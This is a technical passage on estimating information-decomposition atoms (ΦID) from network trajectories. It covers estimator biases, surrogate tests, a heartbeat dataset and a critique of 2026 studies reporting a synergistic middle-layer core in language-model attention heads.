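Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, used a shortcut to divide a vector into two parts. The study analyses an artificial agent that moves around a small grid. The agent has a vector of 16 numbers, z, that represents what it currently perceives, and a vector of 12 numbers, g, that changes slowly and accumulates history. The sequence of values each vector takes over time is its latent trajectory. For each pair of numbers in a vector, Pae calculated the correlation r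 between one number now and the other at the next step, and converted it to mutual information with the Gaussian formula used earlier, M = −½ ln(1 − r²). Pae set the values that were not statistically significant to zero, then treated the numbers as points in a network, with M as the strength of the link between two points. The Fiedler vector of this network assigns similar values to strongly linked points, and the points with positive values form one part and those with negative values the other. If four points form a chain with links of strength 1, 0.1 and 1, the Fiedler vector is roughly proportional to (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), so the cut falls at the weak link in the middle.

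This is fast, but it relies on links between pairs, so it can split a group whose members are related only jointly. Pae then averaged the numbers in each part and applied ΦID to the two averages, which loses more information because numbers that move in opposite directions cancel out. The formula for M makes this cancellation likely. It squares r, so a correlation of −0.9 produces as strong a link as +0.9, and strongly linked numbers tend to end up in the same part. If two standardised numbers have a correlation of −0.9 at the same moment, their average has only 5% of the variance of each.

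Pae also joined z and g into one vector and fixed the division between them. The resulting ΦR measures integration across a boundary that the designer built, whereas ΦR with the automatic division measures integration across the weakest link, wherever it lies.

The electrode study kept every electrode separate instead of averaging. It calculated ΦR for pairs of electrodes, used these values as link strengths, and found the cut with the smallest total link strength across it. This total can count the same information several times if many pairs share it.

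### Missing history and drift

Comparing only two moments can miss a great deal in a non-Markovian system. Suppose a head's activation always repeats its value from two tokens earlier, and consecutive values are independent. The one-step mutual information is then zero, even though the head's history completely determines its next value.

A transformer's latest token and the stored vectors for all earlier tokens together form a state that is sufficient for the next step. This state grows with every token, and the norms of two heads are only a tiny summary of it. The atoms still add up to the TDMI, but they describe only what the present values of those two norms predict one step ahead. Mediano and colleagues suggest reconstructing hidden influences from a longer stretch of the recorded past, which would add dimensions to every calculation.

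Researchers also usually estimate a single distribution by pooling all the transitions in a recording. This assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that the same probabilities apply throughout. There is little reason to expect this of generated text, because the context gets longer with each token and a response may move from restating a problem to calculating to answering.

Drift in activations can look like redundancy. Suppose two heads both have low activations for the first 50 tokens of a response and high activations for the last 50. Of the 99 transitions, 49 go from low to low, 49 from high to high and one from low to high. Pooling these transitions gives 0.93 bits of Red→Red, although neither head's activation helps predict the next one within either half.

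Several precautions can reduce this problem. Pae discarded the first 80 steps of each 500-step run. *Transcranial ultrasound stimulation effect in the redundant and synergistic networks* applied the pairwise recipe to 140 brain regions in sliding windows, which allows the probabilities to change over time but leaves less data for each estimate. Pae also shuffled the time steps within each run to check whether ΦR depended on their order. Shuffling removes drift, storage and interaction together, so a large drop in ΦR shows that order matters but not which of the three caused the drop.

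### Why deterministic networks give finite values

Once its inputs are fixed, a trained network is usually deterministic: the same state always leads to the same next state. If the states are continuous, the mutual information between them can be infinite, because the present state specifies the next one to unlimited precision. The Gaussian formula behaves in the same way as the correlation approaches 1:

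| Correlation | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 3.11 |
| 0.9999 | 4.26 |

Each additional 9 adds about 1.15 nats, without limit. The value is therefore finite only if something makes the next state uncertain, such as the next input in a recurrent network or the random choice of the next token in a language model. Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness in token choice by always choosing the most likely token, so the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of questions and from what the norms leave out.

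Binning also keeps the values finite. The cellular automaton study sorted each series into eight bins with equal numbers of observations, so no channel could carry more than 3 bits. If a channel kept its value, the measured storage would be 3 bits with eight bins and 4 bits with sixteen. Added noise has a similar effect. The amounts of information in two networks can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the bins, noise and inputs are the same for both.

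### Shared input

All the heads in a language model process the same text, so their activations can be related even if no head affects another. For example, two heads that respond to quoted speech will both tend to stay active until the quotation ends, which looks like shared information that persists.

Shared input can also create synergy. Suppose the text contains a slowly changing feature with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next. Each of two heads has an activation equal to this feature plus its own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. For Gaussian variables and MMI, the TDMI is 0.223 nats:

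| Atom | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Red→Red | 0.113 |
| Red→Syn | 0.044 |
| Syn→Red | 0.044 |
| Syn→Syn | 0.022 |

ΦR is 0.110 nats, about half the total, although the heads do not interact. The synergy arises because two noisy readings give a better estimate of the feature than one. Common input can therefore produce synergy, which is a counterexample to Luppi and colleagues' statement that synergy can be viewed as a joint contribution that common input does not drive. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared cues and the persistence of each signal before attributing synergy to interaction.

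### Prediction, causes and mechanisms

The same example illustrates the earlier distinction between prediction and causation. The joint distribution is the product of two factors:

p(present, next) = p(present) × p(next | present)

If a researcher only observes the two heads, both heads' activations reflect the feature in the text, and the atoms show how well the present activations predict the next ones. If the researcher instead sets the present activations at random and lets the model continue, the feature no longer affects them. These random values don't change the next activations, so the TDMI and ΦR are zero, leaving no information to decompose. The observed values correctly measure prediction, but they don't measure any effect of the heads on each other.

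Mediano and colleagues give two further conditions for interpreting the atoms causally. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that causal influences never cancel out so exactly that connected variables look independent.

Interventions are much easier in a neural network than in a brain, but researchers still have to choose how to make them. Many vectors have the same length, so setting a head's norm to 5 does not specify what the head should output. A researcher could rescale the existing vector or substitute one from another text, and the two could have different effects. Setting heads independently can also put the network into states that it never reaches in normal use. The electrode study took an intermediate approach. It estimated its probabilities only from trials in which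 the researchers stimulated the neurons, which controls the input to the network but doesn't set the state of each electrode separately.

Even a causal result does not show that the underlying mechanism is synergistic. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three spins, each of which can point up or down. Every pair of spins tends to point in opposite directions, but three spins cannot all differ from one another. If the tendency is very strong, the spins take six of the eight possible arrangements with equal probability and never take the two in which all three agree. The total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, is then 0.415 bits. Each pair of spins shares 0.082 bits, or 0.245 bits for the three pairs. By this measure, the three spins together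 have more structure than the pairs account for, although the mechanism acts only on pairs.

Whether this counts as high-order behaviour depends on the definition. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) defines order as the smallest group size whose statistics are enough to reconstruct the full distribution, assuming as little else as possible. For the three spins, pairwise statistics are enough at any finite coupling strength, so the behaviour is of order two by this definition, even when the total correlation exceeds the sum of the pairwise values.

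The order of a mechanism also depends on the variables that describe it. In the XOR example, a change of variables turned synergy into unique information. For claims about mechanisms, Riedl and Rosas recommend either removing components or fitting models with interactions of increasing order and comparing how well the models fit.

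## Estimating the atoms from high-dimensional trajectories

A recording of a network gives N transitions, each consisting of a present state and the next one. Computing the atoms under MMI requires nine mutual informations, which must be estimated from these N samples because the underlying probability distribution is unknown. Several methods can do this, but each fails under particular conditions, most commonly when the parts have too many dimensions (numbers per part) for the amount of data. Figures below without a cited source follow from the definitions, and all values are in nats.

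### The Gaussian formula

The simplest method assumes that all the variables are jointly Gaussian. In their study of irreversibility, Luppi and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix of both parts at both moments and then calculate every mutual information from its determinants:

I(U;V) = ½ ln( |Σ_U| |Σ_V| / |Σ_UV| )

Here Σ_U and Σ_V are the covariance matrices of U and V, and Σ_UV is their joint covariance matrix. When U and V are each a single variable, this becomes the formula −½ ln(1 − r²) used earlier. All nine terms can be computed from one covariance matrix, so the calculation takes almost no time.

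Covariances measure only linear relationships. If we write the bits of the parity-preserving system as −1 and 1, every covariance between a present value and a next value is zero, so the formula gives a TDMI of zero instead of 1 bit. Luppi and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with evidence that it describes functional brain activity well. That evidence does not apply to neural network activations, so the assumption needs to be checked separately for them.

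### How unrelated data appear to share information

Even if the data are Gaussian, the formula overestimates mutual information. Two unrelated variables rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. With N independent samples, r² averages about 1/N. For small correlations, −½ ln(1 − r²) is close to r²/2, so the estimated mutual information averages about 1/(2N) when the true value is zero.

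Now let the source have p dimensions and the target q. We can rescale each side so that its own dimensions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The formula is then approximately half the sum of the squared correlations between the p source dimensions and the q target dimensions. There are pq of these, each averaging 1/N, so the bias is

pq/(2N)

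For two parts with d dimensions each, the TDMI is between a 2d-dimensional past and a 2d-dimensional future, so its bias is 2d²/N. The storage of each part has a bias of d²/(2N). Subtracting both from the TDMI leaves a bias of d²/N in ΦWMS. ΦR adds back the smallest of four mutual informations. This minimum is never negative and averages at most d²/(2N), so the bias of ΦR is between d²/N and 1.5d²/N.

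| Dimensions per part | Transitions | Spurious TDMI | Spurious ΦR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.02 | 0.010–0.015 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.10–0.15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 | 1.0–1.5 |

The first row corresponds to a pair of attention heads with one number each, recorded over 100 tokens. Each row has about ten times as much data as the one before, but the bias also grows about tenfold because it depends on the square of the number of dimensions. The values in the second row are about as large as those for the two heads with shared input in the previous section (a TDMI of 0.223 and a ΦR of 0.110), even though the data here contain no relationship at all.

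When d is large, the estimates of the four mutual informations between single parts are all close to d²/(2N), so MMI divides the spurious TDMI equally among Red→Red, Red→Syn, Syn→Red and Syn→Syn. In the last row of the table, each of these atoms is 0.5 nats, so pure noise appears to have both redundancy and synergy.

The approximation is accurate only when the number of dimensions is small compared with N. For independent Gaussian samples, the exact average can be calculated, and it is within about 5% of the approximation in all three rows. With d = 100 and 1,000 transitions, the approximation gives a spurious TDMI of 20, but the exact average is 25. With 500 transitions, the approximation gives 40 and the exact average is 73. The full covariance matrix has 4d rows, so with 400 transitions or fewer its determinant is zero and the formula can't be used.

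For independent Gaussian samples, the exact bias depends only on N and the numbers of dimensions, not on how strongly the variables are related, so a researcher can subtract it from each mutual information estimate. This corrects the average but leaves the random error. In the worked example with four equal mutual informations of 0.212, an estimate from 99 independent transitions would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. MMI adds a further, downward bias because it takes the smallest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be one that is too low.

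### Autocorrelation

Successive activations are often similar, so the transitions in a recording are not independent. Suppose two unrelated heads each have a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next, 0.81 between tokens two steps apart, and so on. The average r² between the two heads is then no longer 1/N but about

(1/N) × (1 + 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 9.5/N

Chance correlations between the heads are as large with these 99 transitions as they would be with only about 10 independent ones. The spurious mutual information between one head's present state and the other's next state therefore rises from 0.005 to about 0.05.

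Much of this ends up in Red→Red. Each head predicts itself well, with a storage of 0.83, so the smallest of the four mutual informations is one of the two between different heads. Slowly changing units therefore tend to look redundant even if they are unrelated. Keeping only widely spaced transitions reduces the problem but discards most of the recording.

### Shrinkage and dimension reduction

Shrinkage makes the covariance matrix more stable by blending it with a simpler one. A common choice is

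S* = (1 − λ)S + λD

where S is the estimated covariance matrix, D contains only its diagonal, and λ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the variances but multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ. As long as no variable is constant, the determinant is then positive for any λ above zero, even with fewer transitions than dimensions.

Shrinkage also removes genuine information. With λ = 0.2, the mutual information in the worked example falls from 0.212 to 0.125, a loss of 41%. The spurious information between two unrelated variables falls by only 36%, so shrinkage has no benefit when each part is a single number. It is more useful in many dimensions, where the determinant without shrinkage may be almost zero. Automatic methods usually choose a larger λ when data are scarce, so ΦR can differ between two networks only because they were recorded for different lengths of time.

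Reducing the number of dimensions is more effective, because the bias is proportional to the square of d. Going from 100 dimensions per part to 5, with 10,000 transitions, cuts the spurious TDMI from 2 to 0.005. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which are not always the ones that predict the future. If a part has one variable with a variance of 100 that changes at random and another with a variance of 1 that persists from step to step, keeping only the first principal component preserves the random variable and loses all the storage.

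One could instead choose the directions in which the present state best predicts the next, but this selects for chance correlations. For unrelated data with 100 dimensions on each side and 10,000 samples, the best pair of directions has a correlation of about 0.2. Under the Gaussian formula, this correlation gives 0.02 nats of mutual information, about 400 times the bias for two variables chosen in advance. The researcher therefore has to choose the directions on one set of recordings and estimate the atoms on another.

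Discarding dimensions cannot increase the true TDMI, so the reduced value is a lower bound on the full one. Individual atoms can increase, however, because summarizing the state can turn storage into synergy, as the example of the head's output length showed.

### Binning

Binning divides the range of each variable into intervals and counts how often each combination occurs. It can detect relationships of any shape, including XOR, if the bins are fine enough. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 8 bins per variable, a part described by 10 variables has more than a billion possible states, so binning is practical only for parts described by one or two variables.

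Even then the bias can be large. For unrelated variables with a and b possible states, it is approximately

(a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N)

*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, the cellular automaton study, used 8 bins for each channel. A pair of channels then has 64 possible states, and the bias in the TDMI is 63 × 63/(2N). With 2,000 independent transitions, this is 0.99 nats. Unlike the Gaussian bias, most of it goes to a single atom:

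| Atom | Spurious value with 8 bins and 2,000 transitions |
|---|---|
| Red→Red | 0.01 |
| Red→Syn | 0.10 |
| Syn→Red | 0.10 |
| Syn→Syn | 0.78 |

The bias is uneven because two channels together have many more possible states than either has alone. Binned noise therefore looks strongly synergistic and barely redundant. Any study that reports this pattern from binned data needs to compare it with the result for unrelated series of the same length.

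The cellular automaton study tested the effect of the number of bins, but only on transfer entropy. It used 4, 8 and 16 bins to repeat the analysis of the period just after damage, for which it had 2,000 time steps. The size of the transfer entropy changed, while the map of its directions stayed broadly the same. Bias would change the size, since the spurious transfer entropy between unrelated cells would be about 0.009 with 4 bins, 0.10 with 8 and 0.90 with 16. The map is less sensitive because it uses the difference between outgoing and incoming transfer entropy, which cancels any bias that is equal in both directions, but this cancellation does not apply to Syn→Syn.

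### Nearest neighbours

The KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, avoids bins by using distances between samples. For each sample, it finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, taking source and target together. It then counts how many samples are within that distance on the source side alone (n_x) and on the target side alone (n_y). The estimate is

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

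where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If source and target are strongly related, samples that are close on one side are usually close on the other too. The counts are then small and the estimate is high.

The method assumes that the probability density hardly changes within the neighbourhood of each sample. This assumption fails in high dimensions because the nearest neighbours are far away. If 100,000 samples are spread evenly through a 4-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that contains one sample on average has sides 6% as long as those of the full cube. In 40 dimensions, the number needed to compute the TDMI for two parts with 10 dimensions each, the sides are 75% as long. The estimated "local" density is then an average over much of each variable's range.

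### Neural bounds

Neural bounds estimate mutual information by training a network to score pairs of source and target states from the same transition higher than pairs the researcher has shuffled. The better the network distinguishes the two kinds of pair, the higher the mutual information must be.

The three bounds that Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested use these scores differently. With T as the network's score, MINE uses

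I ≥ (average of T over genuine pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

and NWJ replaces the logarithm with the average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs. Both depend on an average of exponentials, which a few rare pairs can dominate. If the mutual information is 10 nats, the relevant shuffled pairs can be as rare as one in e^10, or about 22,000. This is why these bounds can need exponentially large datasets to be tight.

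InfoNCE trains a network to pick out a state's true partner from several candidates. Its estimate of mutual information is more stable, but it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 256 candidates, the limit is about 5.5 nats, however much information the states share.

A lower bound on each mutual information does not give a lower bound on each atom, because the atoms come from subtraction. If the estimate of a storage term is too low, subtracting it makes ΦR too high.

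### One network for all nine terms

DIPHINE, introduced by Galeano Muñoz and colleagues in June 2026, is the first neural estimator designed for ΦID. It uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. Training adds increasing amounts of noise to the data, and the network learns the score of the noisy data. The score is the gradient of the log probability density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. It is unrelated to the scores that the neural bounds give to pairs. For a Gaussian variable with mean μ and variance v, the score at x is (μ − x)/v, so it points towards the mean and is larger when the variance is smaller.

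If the present state gives information about the next one, knowing it changes the score of the next state. DIPHINE measures this change at different noise levels τ and adds up the results:

I(U;V) ≈ ∫ ½g² × average of ‖score of V given U − score of V alone‖² dτ

where g is how quickly the process adds noise at that level.

DIPHINE trains one network for all the mutual informations rather than a separate one for each. The network takes all four blocks of data (X1, X2, X1′ and X2′) and a mask with a number for each block. A 1 marks a block whose score the network learns, a 0 marks a block supplied without noise, and a −1 marks a hidden block. For I(X1;X2′), the mask (0, −1, −1, 1) gives the score of X2′ given X1, and (−1, −1, −1, 1) gives the score of X2′ alone. Twelve masks are enough for all nine mutual informations. MMI and Möbius inversion then give the atoms.

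The estimates cannot be negative because they are built from squared differences. For unrelated variables, any error that makes the two scores differ produces spurious information, as in the Gaussian formula. The nine estimates also may not be consistent with any single joint distribution, even though they come from one network, so the earlier proof that ΦR is non-negative under MMI does not apply to them.

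The estimated atoms always add up to the estimated TDMI because Möbius inversion ensures this for any nine numbers, including wrong ones. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues describe this as an internal consistency check, but it can reveal only a programming mistake, not a poor estimate.

### How errors reach the atoms

Their analysis of error propagation applies to any estimator combined with MMI. Each atom is a linear combination of the nine mutual informations, with coefficients of 1, −1 or 0. Red→Red equals a single mutual information, so it includes one estimation error. Syn→Syn includes either four or six, and in either case no other atom includes more.

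Whether the number is four or six depends on which mutual informations are larger. Of the 96 possible orderings, 64 give four errors and 32 give six. Those orderings are not equally likely in practice, however. If each part predicts its own next state better than either part predicts the other's, which is common in slowly changing signals, the number is always six:

Syn→Syn = TDMI + I(X1;X1′) + I(X2;X2′)
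− the larger of I(X1;X1′,X2′) and I(X2;X1′,X2′)
− the larger of I(X1,X2;X1′) and I(X1,X2;X2′)
− the larger of I(X1;X2′) and I(X2;X1′)

If the six errors were independent and equally large, the error in Syn→Syn would be √6, or about 2.4, times the error in Red→Red. Real errors are neither independent nor equally large. The TDMI has the most dimensions and is usually the hardest to estimate, and only the formula for Syn→Syn includes it. But an error that is the same in all nine estimates cancels in Syn→Syn, though not in Red→Red, because the Syn→Syn formula adds three terms and subtracts three.

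In the same situation, ΦR contains the errors of four terms, namely the TDMI, the two storage terms and the smallest of the four mutual informations between single parts. If the smallest term is a storage term, it cancels the same term where ΦR subtracts it, leaving only the errors of the TDMI and the other storage term.

These counts are exact only if the estimated mutual informations are in the right order. The order determines which term MMI selects, so an error that reverses two nearly equal values changes the formula. The analysis also excludes exact ties. Parts that behave alike, such as those in the worked example, are therefore a difficult case.

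### What DIPHINE can estimate so far

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested DIPHINE on Gaussian systems, for which they could calculate the correct answers. They trained it on 100,000 time points, measured the mutual informations on 10,000 others, and repeated every test five times with new data.

| Dimensions per part | Dimensions of the whole state | Mean error in mutual information |
|---|---|---|
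| 1 | 2 | 0.010–0.012 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.015–0.018 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.027–0.033 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.058–0.079 |

With one dimension per part, the average error was about 0.001 for Red→Red and 0.018 to 0.036 for Syn→Syn, as expected from the error analysis. The Syn→Syn error matters little in the decoupled system described earlier, where the true value is 0.647. But it would be about as large as the entire Syn→Syn of the two heads with shared input, which is 0.022.

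They also compared the estimators across seven coupling strengths:

| Estimator | Mutual information error, d = 3 | Mutual information error, d = 10 | Atom error, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPHINE | 0.017–0.022 | 0.068–0.109 | 0.038–0.044 |
| InfoNCE | 0.012–0.015 | 0.097–0.171 | 0.055–0.063 |
| NWJ | 0.014–0.021 | not given | 0.098–0.113 |
| MINE | 0.037–0.051 | 0.438–0.707 | 0.261–0.303 |
| KSG | 0.073–0.119 | 1.145–1.754 | 0.436–0.551 |

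DIPHINE was the most accurate with 10 dimensions per part, while InfoNCE did better with 3. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues write that DIPHINE was more accurate on the atoms with 5 dimensions, but in their results InfoNCE had smaller errors, 0.007 to 0.010 compared with 0.012 to 0.019 for DIPHINE.

The main reason to use a neural estimator is that real data may not be Gaussian. To test DIPHINE on non-Gaussian data, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues stretched or compressed each variable of the Gaussian systems separately, which leaves the true atoms unchanged. DIPHINE was about as accurate as before when this widened the tails, but less accurate when it squeezed all the values into the range from 0 to 1. The test is limited because transforming each variable on its own could make the data Gaussian again. It does not show how well DIPHINE handles relationships such as XOR, which the Gaussian formula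 misses altogether.

The amount of data is another limit. The same study also tested 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 time points with one dimension per part, and the largest improvement came between 1,000 and 10,000. A single response from a language model may have only a few hundred tokens, so a researcher would have to pool many responses.

The hidden states of large language models have thousands of dimensions. A state with 4,096 numbers is about 200 times as large as the largest state in these tests, and nobody can infer the error at that size from results for 2 to 20 dimensions. By the Gaussian formula, an estimate for two halves of 2,048 numbers is finite only with more than 8,192 transitions. Reducing the spurious TDMI to 0.1 would take about 84 million independent transitions, or roughly 850,000 responses of 100 tokens each. This is a practical reason to describe each part by a single number,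 even though doing so discards information.

### Surrogate tests

A researcher can check any of these estimators by running it on surrogate data, which keep most features of the recording but lack the one under study. If the estimated synergy is as high in the surrogates as in the recording, it is not evidence of a relationship between the parts, though this conclusion depends on which features the surrogates keep.

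Luppi and colleagues shuffled the time points in their brain simulations while keeping the regions together. This preserved the covariance between regions at each moment and removed every relationship across time. Comparing the original and shuffled simulations was useful because their measures of irreversibility are absolute differences between atoms, so estimation errors alone can make them positive. The difference in high-order irreversibility between strong and weak coupling was much larger in the original simulations than in the shuffled ones.

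Shuffling is less suitable for testing whether two units interact, because it also removes each unit's storage, and under MMI that storage alone can produce a large Syn→Syn.

Pairing units from different runs solves this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to test heads A and B, and has recorded 100 responses to different prompts. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate Syn→Syn for A and B within the same responses.
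2. Pair A's activations in each response with B's activations in a different one, matching the token positions.
3. Calculate Syn→Syn again with the same estimator and the same number of transitions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with many different pairings.

The surrogates keep each head's storage and autocorrelation, and any drift that depends on position in the response. They also have about the same estimation bias, but they lack any connection between A and B within a single response. The probability that the original value exceeds all 99 surrogate values by chance is about 1%.

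With many pairs of heads, that threshold is too lenient. In a network with 1,000 heads, about 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs would pass the test even if no two heads were related. Testing that many pairs requires a stricter threshold or a correction for multiple tests.

A positive result can still come from shared input, because the members of each surrogate pair process different texts. Using the same text for every run would not help, since a deterministic network would produce the same activations each time and the surrogates would be identical to the original. An intermediate option is different texts of the same kind, such as arithmetic problems with the same wording but different numbers. Surrogates built this way preserve the common structure of the task and remove only what is specific to each problem.

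Another option is to shift one unit's series by many steps relative to the other's. This needs only one run, but it misaligns any shared drift and works poorly for a series of 100 tokens, which is too short for a large shift.

### Two analyses of the same heartbeats

The *Fantasia* recordings of heartbeat and breathing show how much the atoms can vary between analyses. Mediano and colleagues and Galeano Muñoz and colleagues both analysed this database using MMI, and both found higher transfer entropy from breath to heart than from heart to breath. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also found that older people have lower transfer entropy in both directions and a smaller difference between the directions.

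Mediano and colleagues found mostly Syn→Un in the transfer from breath to heart, but Galeano Muñoz and colleagues found mostly Syn→Red in both directions.

Part of the disagreement may come from asking different questions. Syn→Red is a single number that counts towards the transfer entropy in both directions, so finding it in both is only one observation. It also cancels when one direction is subtracted from the other, so it can't explain why breath predicts heart better than heart predicts breath, even if it is the largest atom in both directions. Mediano and colleagues were mainly interested in this asymmetry.

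Differences in preprocessing could explain the rest. Mediano and colleagues followed a published procedure that synchronises the breathing signal with the heartbeat intervals and removes slow trends from the breathing volume. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues state only that they extracted the two series. If they sampled breathing more often, or left slow trends in, each breathing value would predict the next one much better.

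Under MMI, this would increase Syn→Red even if the heart behaved in exactly the same way. When each signal predicts itself better than either predicts the other, the definitions give

Syn→Red = (the smaller of the two signals' predictability from both present values) − (the larger of the two mutual informations from one signal to the other)

Syn→Un (heart) = TE(breath→heart) − Syn→Red

The table uses invented figures. Together, the two present values give 0.60 nats of information about the next heartbeat interval, the transfer entropy from breath to heart is 0.10 nats, and the larger mutual information from one signal to the other is 0.03 nats. Only the predictability of breathing changes.

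| Predictability of the next breath value | TE (breath→heart) | Syn→Red | Syn→Un (heart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.57 | −0.47 |

In the first row, Syn→Un makes up most of the transfer entropy, as Mediano and colleagues found. In the second, Syn→Red is far larger, as in the DIPHINE analysis. A smoother breathing signal is therefore enough to change the first result into the second, although only the original series could show whether this happened.

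The estimators may also have contributed. DIPHINE doesn't assume a particular distribution, so it can detect nonlinear relationships between breathing and heart rate that a Gaussian estimate would miss. The main text of Mediano and colleagues' article does not name the estimator used for these recordings, though they found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with CCS.

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues trained DIPHINE five times for each person and found that the median variance of the atoms between runs was below 0.001. That corresponds to a standard deviation of up to 0.03 nats, with occasional values as high as 0.11. The estimates are therefore fairly repeatable, but they would still contain any error that all five runs share. Researchers could separate the effect of the estimator from that of the preprocessing by applying both estimators to the same preprocessed series and publishing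 the nine mutual informations along with the atoms.

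## Results from large language models

Two studies from 2026 applied ΦID to pairs of attention heads in language models. Both found that synergy relative to redundancy was highest in the middle layers, and that damaging the most synergistic heads hurt performance more than damaging the most redundant ones. The researchers conclude that training gives language models a central region that integrates information, much like the association areas of the human brain. However, the same profile could arise if the activity of middle-layer heads is steady and unlike that of other heads. Middle layers may also matter for reasons unrelated to synergy.

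### The middle-layer pattern

Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues released *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* in January 2026. The colleagues include Mediano, Rosas and Luppi, who also helped develop ΦID. The study covers models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model.

The researchers used 60 prompts, ten from each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, abstract or creative thinking, and social or emotional understanding. The tasks included correcting "He go to school every day" and writing a poem about a journey through a desert. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the norm of every head's output over a 100-token response. They then followed the pairwise procedure described earlier, averaging Syn→Syn and Red→Red over the prompts before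 ranking the heads.

Across the model families, the average synergy-redundancy rank was highest in the middle layers and lower towards both ends. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core" and the rest a "redundant periphery". They connect this with earlier findings that the first layers assemble tokens into larger units, the middle layers handle more abstract processing, and the last layers turn the result back into tokens.

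The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the parts were experts instead of attention heads. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a peculiarity of attention. But an expert that the router skips has no output for that token, so an expert's time series partly reflects the router's choices.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues order the six categories by cognitive complexity but pool them to calculate the profile. Separate profiles would have shown whether the core is more pronounced in tasks that need more integration.

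### Which redundancy rule the study used

The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas describe the analysis as using MMI. Rosas co-authored the study, and the software also suggests that the analysis used MMI.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the code that Mediano's group published. Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid’s documentation!* describes the Python library in that repository as equivalent to the original Matlab toolbox. *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, the lab's reference page for the library's main function, lists a Gaussian estimator and MMI as the defaults. The printed formula also handles only one target, so on its own it can't give a value for Red→Red, one of the two atoms in the ranking. The study therefore most likely used MMI with the Gaussian formula, but only its actual settings could confirm this.

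The choice between the two rules makes little difference to the main concern about Syn→Syn. Both can treat independent units as redundant about their joint next state, which produces the false synergy.

### How the pattern develops during training

If the transformer architecture alone produced the inverted U, an untrained model would have it too. To test this, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed public snapshots of Pythia-1B from different stages of training. The earliest snapshots had no clear pattern across layers. The inverted U emerged gradually in later snapshots and then stabilised.

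This is good evidence that the pattern depends on training, at least in one small model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues go further and suggest that the core may be a marker of "learned competence or intelligence". But training also changes how steady a head's activity is and how closely the head resembles others, and either change could alter the ranking without any integration.

The researchers recorded the heads while the model generated its own response. A barely trained model generates near-random text, so the heads also processed very different text in early and late snapshots. Giving every snapshot the same text would show how much of the change comes from the heads themselves, but the study does not report this control.

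### Network topology

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the heads as points in a network and used the pairwise atoms as the strengths of the links. One network used Syn→Syn and the other used Red→Red. They compared two properties:

- Global efficiency is high when short paths connect most pairs of heads. The distance along a link is the inverse of its strength, and global efficiency is the average of 1/distance over all pairs.
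- Modularity is high when heads form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

The synergy network had higher global efficiency in every model, and the redundancy network had higher modularity. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues regard the match as a sign that brains and language models have converged on a common form of organisation. From this match they predict, for example, that stimulating the brain's synergistic core would make it harder for a person to apply a learned rule in a new context, but no harder to carry out the task itself.

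### How unrelated heads could produce the same results

Under MMI, units that are persistent but unrelated have synergy, so a head whose activity is persistent and unlike that of any other head will score high on synergy and low on redundancy.

An example calculated from the definitions, not taken from either study, shows that this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a network has three early, three middle and three late heads. The early heads all respond to one slowly changing feature of the text, each with its own noise, and the late heads all respond to an unrelated feature in the same way. Each middle head follows a separate signal. All nine heads are equally persistent, each with a storage of 0.113 nats, as in the earlier example of two heads with shared input. Two heads that share a feature then have a Syn→Syn of 0.022 and a Red→Red of 0.113, compared with 0.226 and zero for two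 unrelated heads.

| Heads | Average Syn→Syn (nats) | Average Red→Red (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.175 | 0.028 |
| Middle | 0.226 | 0 |
| Late | 0.175 | 0.028 |

The middle heads rank highest in synergy and lowest in redundancy, although no head combines information from any other. The example also reproduces the contrast between the two networks, with a global efficiency of 0.21 and a modularity of 0 for the synergy network, compared with 0.02 and 0.5 for the redundancy network. The synergy network is dense because it links unrelated heads, while the redundancy network links only heads that share a feature.

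Real models may not work like this, but the assumptions are plausible. Early heads could resemble each other because they all react to the current token, and late heads because they all help predict the next one. Middle heads could follow different aspects of the context, such as the topic, the tone or the stage of an argument. Training could produce all of this, so the Pythia-1B result is compatible with it. The resemblance to the brain does not rule out this explanation either, because the language-model study used the same method as the brain research, and any distortion from the method could appear in both.

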